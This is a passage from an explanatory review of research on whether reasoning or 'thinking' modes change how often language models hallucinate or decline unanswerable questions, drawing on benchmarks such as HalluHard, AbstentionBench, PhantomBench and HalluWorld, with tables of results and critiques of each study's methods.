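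HalluHard has 950 opening questions, 250 each in law, medicine and academic research and 200 in programming. Another language model writes a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so every conversation has three answers. The model being tested is instructed to cite a source for each factual claim. For the subjects other than programming, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions and sampled up to five cited claims from each answer. The judge, GPT-5-mini with web search, looks for the cited work and reads its full text where it can, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't fully support the claim. For programming, the judge reads the whole answer and counts it as hallucinated if it contains any invented package, function or installation command.

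The first three rows of this table compare one model with thinking off and on. The last two compare a model without and with web search. All figures are hallucination rates in percent.

| Comparison | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, thinking off → on | 52.8 → 46.9 | 91.1 → 87.3 | 92.8 → 83.8 | 50.3 → 41.2 | 71.8 → 64.8 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking off → on | 46.4 → 33.5 | 79.4 → 75.3 | 72.7 → 74.0 | 36.8 → 32.2 | 58.8 → 53.8 |
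| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking off → on | 56.4 → 55.7 | 90.1 → 88.6 | 89.0 → 88.1 | 67.8 → 74.6 | 75.8 → 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, search off → on | 33.5 → 35.6 | 75.3 → 52.6 | 74.0 → 48.8 | 32.2 → 15.8 | 53.8 → 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search off → on | 44.8 → 33.0 | 84.0 → 29.6 | 85.6 → 29.2 | 25.7 → 29.0 | 60.0 → 30.2 |

Thinking lowered the average hallucination rate by 7 points for GPT-5 and 5 points for GPT-5.2. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it raised the rate in programming and made almost no difference elsewhere. None of the three models shows an increase like the ones Chen and colleagues found, but both modes of each model have had the same reasoning training, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of that training.

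A side experiment with 350 short questions suggests why the GPT models gained and DeepSeek's didn't. The questions were about obscure or invented things, such as little-known artworks and nonexistent research papers. With thinking on, GPT-5.2 declined to answer much more often, especially about obscure items that do exist, while DeepSeek's model declined less often. Fan and colleagues suggest that effective thinking makes a model more aware of the limits of its knowledge.

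The HalluHard team adds on its *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* that stronger reasoning can increase the risk of hallucination by producing longer answers with more claims. Its own results on legal questions don't show this increase. GPT-5.2's answers contained 1,267 claims for the judge to check with thinking off and 1,477 at high effort, but its hallucination rate fell from 46.4% to 25.7%. The rate was 28.8% at low effort and rose to 33.5% at medium before falling again. Claude Opus 4.5 cited nearly 50% more sources at high effort than at low, and its hallucination rate hardly changed.

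Web search helped more than thinking did, by 16 points for GPT-5.2 and 30 for Opus 4.5. It mainly improved the sources themselves. On research questions, the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty citation fell from 38.6% to 7.0%. Even with search, 29.5% of Opus 4.5's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's went beyond what the cited source supports. One reason is that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, so they often cited papers they hadn't read in full.

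### What HalluHard adds, and its errors

HalluHard tests models over a whole conversation, so it can measure whether they build on their own mistakes, which a short quiz with one answer per question can't. In the three subjects where answers cite sources, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on, and between 3% and 20% of the false references in a model's first answer reappeared later. In programming the rate fell, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower.

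HalluHard's rates are high partly because its rules are strict. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the citation is wrong, even if the claim is true, or if the source supports only part of the claim. The judge rejected one real article because the model gave its last page as 644 instead of 645. But the rates leave out claims without citations, so uncited false claims don't count against a model.

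Missing evidence remains a problem too. In one legal answer, the model correctly cited a real court decision. The judge found it online but marked the reference as failed because it couldn't confirm the page numbers. Reading full texts helps. On about 120 research claims, the judge agreed with two human checkers 88% of the time about whether the source supported the claim, compared with 82% for an older grader that sees only search excerpts. The two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. In law, a person agreed with the judge on 86 of 100 such decisions.

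The judge's error rate of 12% to 14% is larger than the average gain from thinking in either GPT model. If its mistakes were equally common in both modes, they would make a real difference look smaller but wouldn't create a false one. They could produce a false gain only if the judge were more lenient with answers written after thinking, for instance because their citations were fuller and easier to find. Fan and colleagues didn't compare the judge's accuracy between the two modes.

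## Questions that have no answer

To grade a long answer, a judge has to find evidence for every claim, and HalluHard's judge disagreed with people on about one claim in eight. Questions that have no answer avoid most of this work. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The question leaves out the dog's weight, so a model that names a dose has made it up, and the judge only needs to decide whether the model named one.

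Questions like this also separate a model's tendency to answer from its knowledge. On SimpleQA, a model can give fewer wrong answers either by getting more right or by declining more often. Here, more knowledge about dogs won't produce the right dose without the dog's weight, so the only good reply is to decline, ask for the weight or explain the problem. The choice of hallucination rate also matters less because there are no right answers. The wrong-answer rate equals the guess rate, and the error rate among attempts is always 100%.

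### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues, who work at Meta, combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions, some answerable and some not. The unanswerable ones are of six kinds:

- questions with no known answer, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics
- questions with a false premise, such as when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*
- questions with missing context, like the one about the dog
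- questions with unclear intent, such as when "we" last missed a basketball tournament, with no team named
- subjective questions, such as who is the most innovative inventor of today
- questions whose answer may have changed since the model's training, such as a television series' current audience score

A direct answer to these questions isn't always a hallucination. For example, a model that names its favorite inventor has given an opinion. A model can correctly answer a question with a false premise by correcting the premise, such as by saying that Mark Twain wrote the book, so knowledge helps with these questions. Missing context is the clearest of the six kinds and has the most datasets.

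A small Llama model classified each reply as abstaining or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. It counted hedged replies and requests for clarification as abstention. The figures below are average percentages across the datasets.

| Counterpart → reasoning model | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 78 → 81 | 66 → 46 |
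| Qwen2.5-32B → s1.1-32B | 75 → 80 | 71 → 43 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 75 → 80 | 69 → 66 |

In the first two pairs, abstention fell by an average of 24 percentage points. Kirichenko and colleagues write this as "24%", but the relative drop is about 35%. These pairs test the effect of training better than most, because the developers trained each reasoning model directly from its counterpart.

However, both of these reasoning models learned by imitating written reasoning, without reinforcement learning. In Yao and colleagues' comparisons, distilled models also did badly, while models trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning did well. o1, which had reinforcement learning, declined to answer only 3 points less often than GPT-4o, and it did better than GPT-4o on two sets of false-premise questions. Kirichenko and colleagues did find slightly fewer refusals after reinforcement learning in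 another model family, Tülu 3. There is therefore good evidence of a large fall in refusals for the two imitation-trained models, but not for reasoning models in general.

The procedure may also have exaggerated the fall for s1.1. Kirichenko and colleagues added "Final Answer:" after the model's reasoning, a cue to answer rather than ask for more information. They gave Qwen2.5 no such cue.

### Mathematics and science

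R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1 also declined to answer less often than their counterparts on mathematics and science problems that can't be solved, even though reasoning training concentrates on this kind of material and might be expected to help. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of these problems by taking questions from three well-known benchmarks and deleting everything before the final question. The rest came from an existing set of unsolvable word problems.

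In one of the altered problems, the task is to find how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down when it is 3 meters above the ground. Solving it requires the ladder's length and the speed of its foot, but the problem includes neither. The missing length comes up several times in s1.1's chain of thought, which even includes the possibility that the user forgot to give it. The model then tries several lengths, works backwards from the multiple-choice options and generates a comment that it is going in circles. It gives 6√2 as its final answer, without a caveat.

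### Doubt in the reasoning

When the judge read the chain of thought as well as the final answer, it found more expressions of uncertainty, often followed by a confident answer, as in the ladder problem. It also found more of them on questions that do have answers, especially from s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticize its own work. Some of these expressions are therefore a habit of style and a poor guide to whether a question can be answered.

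Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, read 240 replies in which gpt-oss-20b or Qwen3-32B had supported a false claim. In 57% of these replies, the model had expressed uncertainty in its reasoning. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often similar doubt led to a correct reply. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but often don't decline to answer when it isn't.

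If models can often detect the problem, an instruction might be enough to make them mention it. Kirichenko and colleagues used a system prompt, standing instructions that the user doesn't see, to tell models to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to ask for clarification when a question was unclear or based on a mistake. Both reasoning and non-reasoning models abstained more often, with little increase in needless refusals. Part of the problem is therefore default behavior that instructions can change. Kirichenko and colleagues consider the prompt useful in practice but doubt that it fixes the models' underlying difficulty in reasoning about uncertainty.

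### More pairs and other kinds of question

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, tested six more pairs, including two from the Qwen3 family and one from Olmo 3.1. They used 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from QuestBench, a test that includes school mathematics problems with one value removed. They warned every model in the prompt that information might be missing.

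Every reasoning model did worse at declining unanswerable questions than at answering the others. The non-reasoning versions showed the opposite pattern overall, mainly because of four of the six model pairs. Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning training. But they compare the gap between the two scores, which would grow if a reasoning model answered more questions correctly and declined just as often as before. Their result supports AbstentionBench's finding but is less direct evidence that reasoning models abstain less.

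The reasoning models usually mentioned that information was missing within the first quarter of their chain of thought, but kept going. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small reasoning models with a reward for declining when a question had no answer. All four declined more of the unanswerable questions after training, and on average they lost only 2 or 3 points of accuracy on the answerable ones. Reasoning models can learn to abstain if they are rewarded for it in training. The training questions came from the same two benchmarks as the test questions, so the improvement may be smaller on other material.

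Reasoning looks better on questions with false premises. Sathyanathan and colleagues turned about 13,000 claims into questions and requests, many of which took the claim for granted, and gave them to six models with thinking on and off. Thinking made every model better at rejecting false claims, by 2 to 13 points. But four of the six got worse on claims that were partly true, where the right response was to take neither side. Thinking seems to have helped the models check facts but made them less likely to stay neutral.

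Results on other material are mixed. In *TRAPSBench* (2026), which asks unanswerable questions about videos, thinking raised abstention by 4 to 13 points for one of Google's Gemini Flash models and lowered it for another model. Peter Gostev's BullshitBench consists of 100 nonsensical questions. Arena, which publishes rankings of AI models, reports that more thinking does not reliably help models challenge such questions and makes several model families worse at it. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique of the test, argues that its score heavily rewards a blunt style of refusal, so it measures more than the ability to spot nonsense.

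### PhantomBench

Jung and Gonen made the 62,411 invented names in PhantomBench by recombining parts of real ones. The invented names include a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human" and an accident called the "Delta Air train crash". They discarded any name that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then asked models whether each thing exists, what it is, and when and where it originated or happened.

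Their hallucination rate is the share of replies that do not abstain. Saying that the thing asked about doesn't seem to exist counts as abstaining. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the replies, and on a sample of 120 it agreed with human readers about as well as those readers agreed with one another.

Jung and Gonen ran most of the 23 models on smaller subsets of the names. The table shows hallucination rates in percent for their main comparison, averaged over one subset of about 1,100 technical terms and another of 1,200 named events, works and places. The second column shows the group they put each model in.

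| Model | Group | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Core | 4.8 | 9.6 | 7.6 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Core | 4.5 | 12.5 | 7.8 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Core | 10.9 | 17.2 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Core | 7.3 | 24.0 | 10.4 | 18.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Core | 23.8 | 51.2 | 26.1 | 39.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Core | 40.4 | 86.6 | 73.3 | 85.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | Reasoning | 4.4 | 58.1 | 55.6 | 76.5 |
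| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | Reasoning | 3.2 | 49.4 | 34.2 | 55.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning | 12.3 | 66.9 | 45.8 | 61.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Proprietary | 6.9 | 32.4 | 25.1 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proprietary | 10.8 | 39.2 | 24.0 | 32.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Proprietary | 7.7 | 27.9 | 8.9 | 20.4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Proprietary | 7.7 | 36.2 | 14.2 | 27.4 |

gpt-oss-20b's answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. At low reasoning effort, it treated an invented thing as real 4% of the time when asked whether the thing existed, but 77% of the time when asked where it came from or took place. The model could usually recognize an invented name, but it usually didn't when the question assumed the thing was real.

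Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more than non-reasoning ones, but the table is weak evidence for this. The reasoning group has only two models, and Gemma 3 12B, which has no long chain of thought, did worse on average than either. Qwen3-8B, which did very well, is in the core group even though it had reasoning training, and Google's Gemini 2.5 models can reason too.

Size may also matter, since both models in the reasoning group are larger than any in the core group. Qwen3-32B hallucinated on 29% of the questions about places, compared with 11% for Qwen3-8B. But R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which is the same size as Qwen3-32B, hallucinated on 61%, about twice as many, so size alone is unlikely to explain its result.

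Raising gpt-oss-20b's effort from low to medium lowered its rate on all four kinds of question. But at medium effort many replies reached the length limit before giving an answer, and Jung and Gonen left these out. For questions about where a term came from, only 25% of replies were complete. If every unfinished reply had treated the name as real, medium effort would have had a lower rate than low effort only on questions about what a term means, by about 2 points. Jung and Gonen did not report results for high effort because too few replies were complete.

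### Models that decline too much

A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% on PhantomBench, and it would be useless.

AbstentionBench partly guards against this by including answerable questions. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses a version in which 45% of the 8,220 prompts are unanswerable, so a model that always declined would be right less than half the time. Kirichenko and colleagues found that on most datasets nearly all refusals were justified. R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1 also scored below their counterparts on a combined measure that penalizes needless refusals. Excess caution in the older models therefore doesn't explain the fall.

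For PhantomBench, Jung and Gonen asked eight models the same kinds of question about real things that appear at least 500 times in their document collection. Most models declined questions about invented things much more often than questions about real ones. But the three core models with the lowest hallucination rates (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B) also tended to decline more questions about real things, so their low rates came partly from declining more often in general.

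Neither gpt-oss-20b nor R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was among the eight. These two models' high rates on invented names could mean that they are worse at telling real things from invented ones, or only that they decline to answer less often, whatever the question. In Mazur's test, for example, o3 and o4-mini declined less often than GPT-4o whether or not the article contained the answer.

Some refusals about real things are also reasonable. If someone asks where a medical term was discovered, a good reply may be that the question doesn't apply, and the judge counts that as a refusal. Jung and Gonen found that this kind of reply made up a larger share of refusals for well-known things than for invented ones. A model's refusal rate on real things therefore overstates how often it is too cautious.

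A refusal can also contain falsehoods. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies in which a model had abstained and found false information in 11 of them. For instance, Mistral 7B replied that the "Delta Air train crash" was not a widely known incident, then described a made-up collision at Los Angeles airport.

### From unanswerable questions to ordinary ones

Most questions people ask have answers, and a model that declines fewer of them will get some of the extra ones right. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) finds that longer thinking makes models attempt more of these questions. A low abstention score therefore doesn't show how many false statements a model makes in ordinary use.

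PhantomBench's results may carry over to questions about rare real things. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and subset, abstention on invented things correlated strongly (0.78) with abstention on real things that appear 15 times or fewer in the document collection, and much more weakly (0.31) with abstention on well-known things. A model that describes invented diseases is therefore also likely to attempt questions about rare real ones, where it has a fair chance of being wrong.

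The two kinds of evidence can be combined for R1-Distill-Llama-70B. In Yao and colleagues' tests, its SimpleQA accuracy was 5 points lower than Llama 3.3 70B's. If it also declined less often there, as it did on AbstentionBench, its share of wrong answers was more than 5 points higher than Llama's.

The same argument doesn't extend to the full R1 or to o1, which both did better than their counterparts on Mazur's unanswerable questions. AbstentionBench includes questions about supplied texts too, so the type of question is unlikely to be the whole reason for the difference. The training recipe is a more likely reason, but no study has tested R1 and V3 on AbstentionBench.

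Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots often declined questions about invented things after searching the web for them, probably because the search found nothing. They did not measure how often this happened, and they warn that searching may work less well for rare real subjects, where it returns a few results that the model can misread.

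## The same model with thinking switched on and off

Comparing one model's answers with thinking on and off avoids the differences in parameters that complicate comparisons between two models. In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, only the prompt changes. With thinking off, the prompt already contains an empty chain of thought, so the model goes straight to its answer.

Comparing the two modes can't measure the effect of reasoning training, because both modes share it. Suppose a model answered 30% of questions wrongly before reasoning training, and afterward answers 40% wrongly with thinking off and 35% with thinking on. The comparison would show thinking reducing wrong answers by 5 percentage points, even though the model gives more wrong answers in either mode than it did before training. The comparison can also overstate the benefit of thinking, because a model that mostly practiced answering after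 a chain of thought may do unusually badly without one.

Other settings can differ between the modes. Alibaba recommends slightly different sampling settings for each mode of Qwen3, and one of the studies below allowed models much longer outputs with thinking on.

### Recall of single facts

For *Thinking to Recall*, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues at Google and two Israeli universities tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They used the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified and another 1,000 built from four templates, such as who wrote a given book or who is married to a given person. Each model answered every question up to 100 times with thinking on and up to 100 times with it off, without web search.

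Their measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* answers to a question is right. If *c* of *n* sampled answers are right, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. For a question with 5 right answers out of 100, pass@1 is 5%, pass@10 is 42% and pass@100 is 100%. Averaged over all the questions, pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Higher values of *k* show whether a model can produce the right answer at all, even if it rarely does.

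Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions. The gap often widened as *k* grew, and at some values of *k* thinking nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's score on SimpleQA Verified. If thinking had only raised the odds of answers that were already likely, the gap would have shrunk with more attempts. Thinking seems to have given the models access to facts they almost never produced when answering directly.

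But pass@k measures whether at least one of k answers is right, not how often a model hallucinates. A model that made up 99 answers to each question and got one right would score 100% on pass@100. Even pass@1 measures only accuracy, which counts abstentions the same as wrong answers. The results are good evidence that thinking helps models recall facts, but they don't show whether it makes them state fewer falsehoods.

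### Meaningless text and related facts

Most of these questions need only one fact, so there is little to work out step by step. In one of several experiments to find out why thinking helped anyway, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and then had the model answer. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 20.6% with thinking off to 26.2% with the repeated sentence, and accuracy on the template questions rose from 45.7% to 55.4%.

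Part of this gain could come from the mode itself, if Flash had more practice at answering with thinking on. To check, they also tested Flash with the sentence appearing only once. Repeating the sentence gave consistently better results, so the extra length itself helped. They attribute this to the extra computation the model gets from generating more tokens before the answer, whatever the content of those tokens.

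One question was what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Flash answered 2019 with thinking off and 2018, the right year, with thinking on. Its chain of thought contained only the question again and a plan to search the web, which Flash couldn't do. Flash also answered 2018 with the repeated filler, but got the year wrong with the single sentence.

Filler never matched real thinking across the full range of *k*, but it came close on a single attempt. With its normal chain of thought, Flash got 27.9% right on nearly the same SimpleQA Verified questions and 56.9% on nearly the same template questions. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore didn't depend on the content of the chain of thought.

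Over many attempts, the content of the chain of thought mattered more than its length. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from each chain, removed any that repeated the question or revealed the answer, and gave the rest to Flash with thinking off. This recovered most of the improvement in pass@k and worked much better than meaningless text of similar length. They call the effect factual priming, because recalling related facts helps the model recall the right one.

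For example, with thinking off, Flash named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. It also answered correctly with thinking off when the prompt included the facts from that list, except the one that revealed the answer. When the prompt contained filler instead of those facts, it named the seventh king.

### False facts in the chain of thought

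The facts a model recalls while thinking can be false. Gekhman and colleagues used Flash with web search to check the facts in 100 of its own chains of thought for each question. The table shows the percentage of chains that ended in a right answer.

| Questions | All facts correct | At least one false fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4 | 26.4 |
| Template questions | 71.1 | 32.2 |

These gaps could arise just because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared chains of thought with and without a false fact for the same question, using questions with at least ten of each. They plotted how often the chains with a false fact ended in a right answer against how often the others did. If false facts made no difference, the fitted line should have a slope of about 1. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, so a chain with a false fact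 was less likely to end in a right answer even when the question was the same.

The effect within a question looks much smaller than the raw gaps. In a simulation that also compared chains for the same question, choosing only chains that stated facts gave 30.2% accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, and leaving out those with a false fact raised it to 31.3%. The same exclusion raised accuracy on the template questions from 58.4% to 59.8%. The slopes may also exaggerate the effect, because random variation flattens a fitted line when some groups are as small as ten.

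These results also don't establish that false facts cause wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues didn't insert false facts into otherwise sound chains of thought, and a chain that is already leading to a wrong answer may come to include false facts. They also instructed their checker to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence for it, so it may have marked some obscure but true facts as false. They checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with all of them.

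### Answers that thinking corrects and spoils

A rise in average accuracy can hide answers that thinking made worse. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Kaishen Wang and colleagues, University of Maryland) counts both the answers that improved and those that got worse. It compares five Qwen3 models' answers to each TriviaQA question with thinking on and off.

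The 8-billion-parameter model answered 52.18% of the questions correctly without thinking and 56.42% with it, a net gain of 4.24 points. Thinking corrected a wrong answer on 11.74% of the questions but made a right answer wrong on 7.50%. The model therefore lost 14% of the answers it had got right without thinking (7.50 ÷ 52.18).

The first four columns of figures are percentages of all questions. The last two are shares of the answers that were right or wrong with thinking off.

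| Model | Right with thinking off | Corrected | Spoiled | Net gain | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.70 | 12.32 | 5.38 | 6.94 | 22% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.79 | 12.15 | 5.83 | 6.32 | 15% | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.18 | 11.74 | 7.50 | 4.24 | 14% | 25% |
| Qwen3-14B | 59.11 | 10.45 | 6.75 | 3.70 | 11% | 26% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.19 | 10.22 | 6.27 | 3.95 | 10% | 26% |

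The largest model's accuracy in each mode nearly matches what Yao and colleagues found for the same model. Larger models kept more of their right answers and corrected a larger share of their wrong ones, but their net gains were smaller because they had fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to lose.

The balance also depends on the questions. The next table shows the 8-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA and three other tests. NQ_Open consists of questions people typed into Google, PopQA of questions about people and things that are often obscure, and GSM8K of school mathematics problems.

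| Test | Corrected | Spoiled | Net gain | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 11.74 | 7.50 | 4.24 | 14% |
| NQ_Open | 9.42 | 8.12 | 1.30 | 21% |
| PopQA | 7.07 | 4.56 | 2.51 | 21% |
| GSM8K | 5.99 | 0.88 | 5.11 | 1% |

(The PopQA gain is uncertain, because the study's table of overall scores implies 1.6 points.)

On NQ_Open, thinking changed nearly as many right answers to wrong ones as wrong answers to right ones, while in mathematics it made very few right answers wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because each step in a mathematics problem can follow from the information given, whereas more thinking about a half-remembered fact adds no evidence and can lead the model to something false. In one of their examples, a Qwen3 model was asked which country administers Christmas Island. It correctly answered Australia with thinking off, but with thinking on it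 confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. When thinking made a right answer wrong, the chain of thought often contained remarks such as "But wait" and "but I'm getting confused".

Wang and colleagues call the spoiled answers "thinking-induced hallucination", but some of them may not be hallucinations. Their judge could label an answer as not attempted, and they counted those answers as wrong. If a model answered correctly without thinking but replied "I don't know" after thinking, its answer would count as spoiled even though it said nothing false.

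Chance also inflates the counts of answers that thinking spoils and corrects, because the models' outputs are partly random. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in either mode, thinking will appear to spoil its answer a quarter of the time and correct it another quarter. These changes cancel out on average, so the net gain is more reliable than either count.

Some differences between the modes are clearly real, however. To find training questions, Wang and colleagues sampled six answers per mode to each of 76,523 other TriviaQA questions. For the 4-billion-parameter model, about 7% of the questions had a gap between modes of at least five answers out of six, which luck would seldom produce. The 7% includes questions on which thinking helped, so it doesn't show how often thinking reliably did harm.

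### Gridworlds, chess and terminal records

Factual quizzes test memory, but a model can also make false statements about information it has been given. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests this in settings where a program can compute the right answer. One is a gridworld, a simple game map with rooms, doors and objects, given to the model as text. The others are chess positions and records of an AI agent's work in a computer terminal.

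Perceptual questions are about things the model can read directly, such as how many blue balls are in view. Causal questions are about the effects of actions or events, such as which parts of a room will still be passable as a flood rises. Liu and colleagues count any false answer as a hallucination, so their hallucination rates include mistakes in working out a chess move, which many researchers would call reasoning errors.

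In the gridworld, thinking lowered Claude Opus 4.6's perceptual error rate from 3.7% to 1.7% but raised its causal error rate from 20.1% to 25.2%. The table gives error rates in percent with thinking off and then on, at medium effort. The last column also covers question types that the table doesn't list.

| Setting | Model | Perceptual | Causal | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.7 → 1.7 | 20.1 → 25.2 | 5.9 → 6.4 |
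| Gridworld | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 → 1.1 | 19.7 → 24.0 | 7.2 → 7.7 |
| Gridworld | GPT-5.5 | 0.3 → 0.4 | 24.5 → 25.3 | 4.8 → 5.0 |
| Chess | Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.0 → 22.7 | 50.0 → 48.0 | 33.3 → 24.7 |
| Chess | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3 → 10.7 | 49.0 → 44.0 | 39.7 → 19.8 |
| Chess | GPT-5.5 | 47.3 → 0.0 | 43.0 → 1.0 | 48.3 → 0.3 |
| Terminal | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.7 → 18.1 | 10.4 → 9.4 | 20.8 → 17.8 |
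| Terminal | GPT-5.5 | 18.1 → 1.0 | 6.6 → 0.9 | 13.6 → 5.9 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that causal questions require open-ended prediction, so more thinking gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate steps. But causal errors fell in the other two settings, so thinking doesn't generally make models worse at predicting consequences.

Thinking affected Opus 4.6 unevenly across the gridworld's nine causal levels. Liu and colleagues class six of these levels as especially hard. Thinking lowered the error rate on four of the six and raised it on the other two, by about 4 points at most. The overall rise of 5 points must therefore come mainly from the remaining three levels (which involve a fire barrier, a flooding room and a choice of paths), and that is a narrow basis for a general claim about causal reasoning.

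The large improvements in the other settings also need caution, because the token limits were unequal. By default, models had 256 tokens for an answer, plus about 16,000 for thinking when it was on. GPT-5.5 fell from 48.3% to 0.3% in chess with thinking on, but with thinking off it had almost no space to work through the position. Liu and colleagues treat the gap between thinking and non-thinking models in the terminal setting as an upper bound. The unequal limits can't explain the rise in causal errors in the gridworld, where the models did worse with more room.

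The terminal test also includes about 100 questions that may require a model to recognize that the record doesn't settle the matter. GPT-5.5's error rate on these rose from 19.2% to 23.1% with thinking at medium effort, a difference of only about four questions, while its errors on every other type of question fell sharply. Sonnet 4.6's error rate on the same questions fell from 41.3% to 36.5%.

### Step-by-step prompts in medicine

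Before models had a thinking switch, researchers compared a model's answers with and without a request to reason. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) tested 11 models this way, adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions. The seven tasks included noticing that none of the options in a multiple-choice question was right, recognizing a nonsensical medical question, and giving the title of a research article from its database number.

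Step-by-step reasoning reduced hallucinations by a statistically significant amount in 86.4% of the comparisons, though this figure doesn't measure how large the reductions were. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy rose from 87.6% to more than 97%, which would cut its errors by about three quarters.

Each model was compared with itself, so differences in medical knowledge between models can't explain the result. But the study asked for steps through a prompt instead of switching a thinking mode on and off. Some of the 11 models had no reasoning training and probably wrote only a short explanation before answering. Others, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, were reasoning models that may have been thinking even without the prompt. The study is therefore good evidence that asking for steps helps on these medical tasks, but weaker evidence about the long chains of thought that reasoning training produces.

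Doctors who reviewed the remaining hallucinations attributed 64% to 72% of them to mistakes about cause or the order of events, and fewer to missing knowledge. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) reports the opposite result, with reasoning models hallucinating in 68.7% of cases and the others in 64.7%, but it compares different models.

### Which tasks benefit from thinking

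The next table brings these results together with the comparisons of thinking modes from earlier sections. Every row compares a model with itself.

| Task | Effect of turning thinking on | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a single fact | More right answers for every model on nearly every test | Gekhman and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, Yao and colleagues |
| School mathematics | More right answers, with very few spoiled | Wang and colleagues |
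| Reading details from a description | Fewer errors in seven of eight comparisons | Liu and colleagues |
| Predicting the effects of an action | More errors in the gridworld, fewer in chess and terminal records | Liu and colleagues |
| Rejecting a false claim | Better for all six models | Sathyanathan and colleagues |
| Staying neutral on a partly true claim | Worse for four of six models | Sathyanathan and colleagues |
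| Long answers with cited sources | Fewer hallucinations for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, slightly more for DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fan and colleagues |
| Noticing that a text has no answer | Fewer invented answers but more missed ones for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Mazur |
| Summarizing a short text | Almost no change for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Vectara |

Thinking helps most reliably when a question has a definite answer that the model can recall, calculate or read from the text. It can still turn a right answer into a wrong one, especially when the model recalls the fact only vaguely and the question contains nothing to check it against.

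The evidence is less consistent when the best reply is to decline or take no side. With thinking on, GPT-5.2 declined more of HalluHard's questions about obscure and invented things, while DeepSeek-V3.2 declined fewer. The effect probably depends on how developers trained each model to use its thinking.

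## Longer thinking in the same model

Comparing a model with thinking on and off doesn't show what happens when it thinks for longer. James Xu Zhao, Bryan Hooi and See-Kiong Ng of the National University of Singapore tested this on 14 reasoning models in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, first posted in September 2025. Longer thinking seldom made the models more accurate, and it led five of them to give more wrong answers, mostly because they declined fewer questions.

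### Three tests and three ways to lengthen thinking

Zhao, Hooi and Ng used only closed-book questions. They took 800 from SimpleQA and 600 from FACTS Parametric, which reflects what the public wants to know. They also used all 824 questions from FRAMES, which often need several facts. For one of these, a model has to work out which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died.

The method of lengthening depended on the model:

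- GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, gpt-oss-20b and Grok-3 mini have a reasoning effort setting, which went from low to high.
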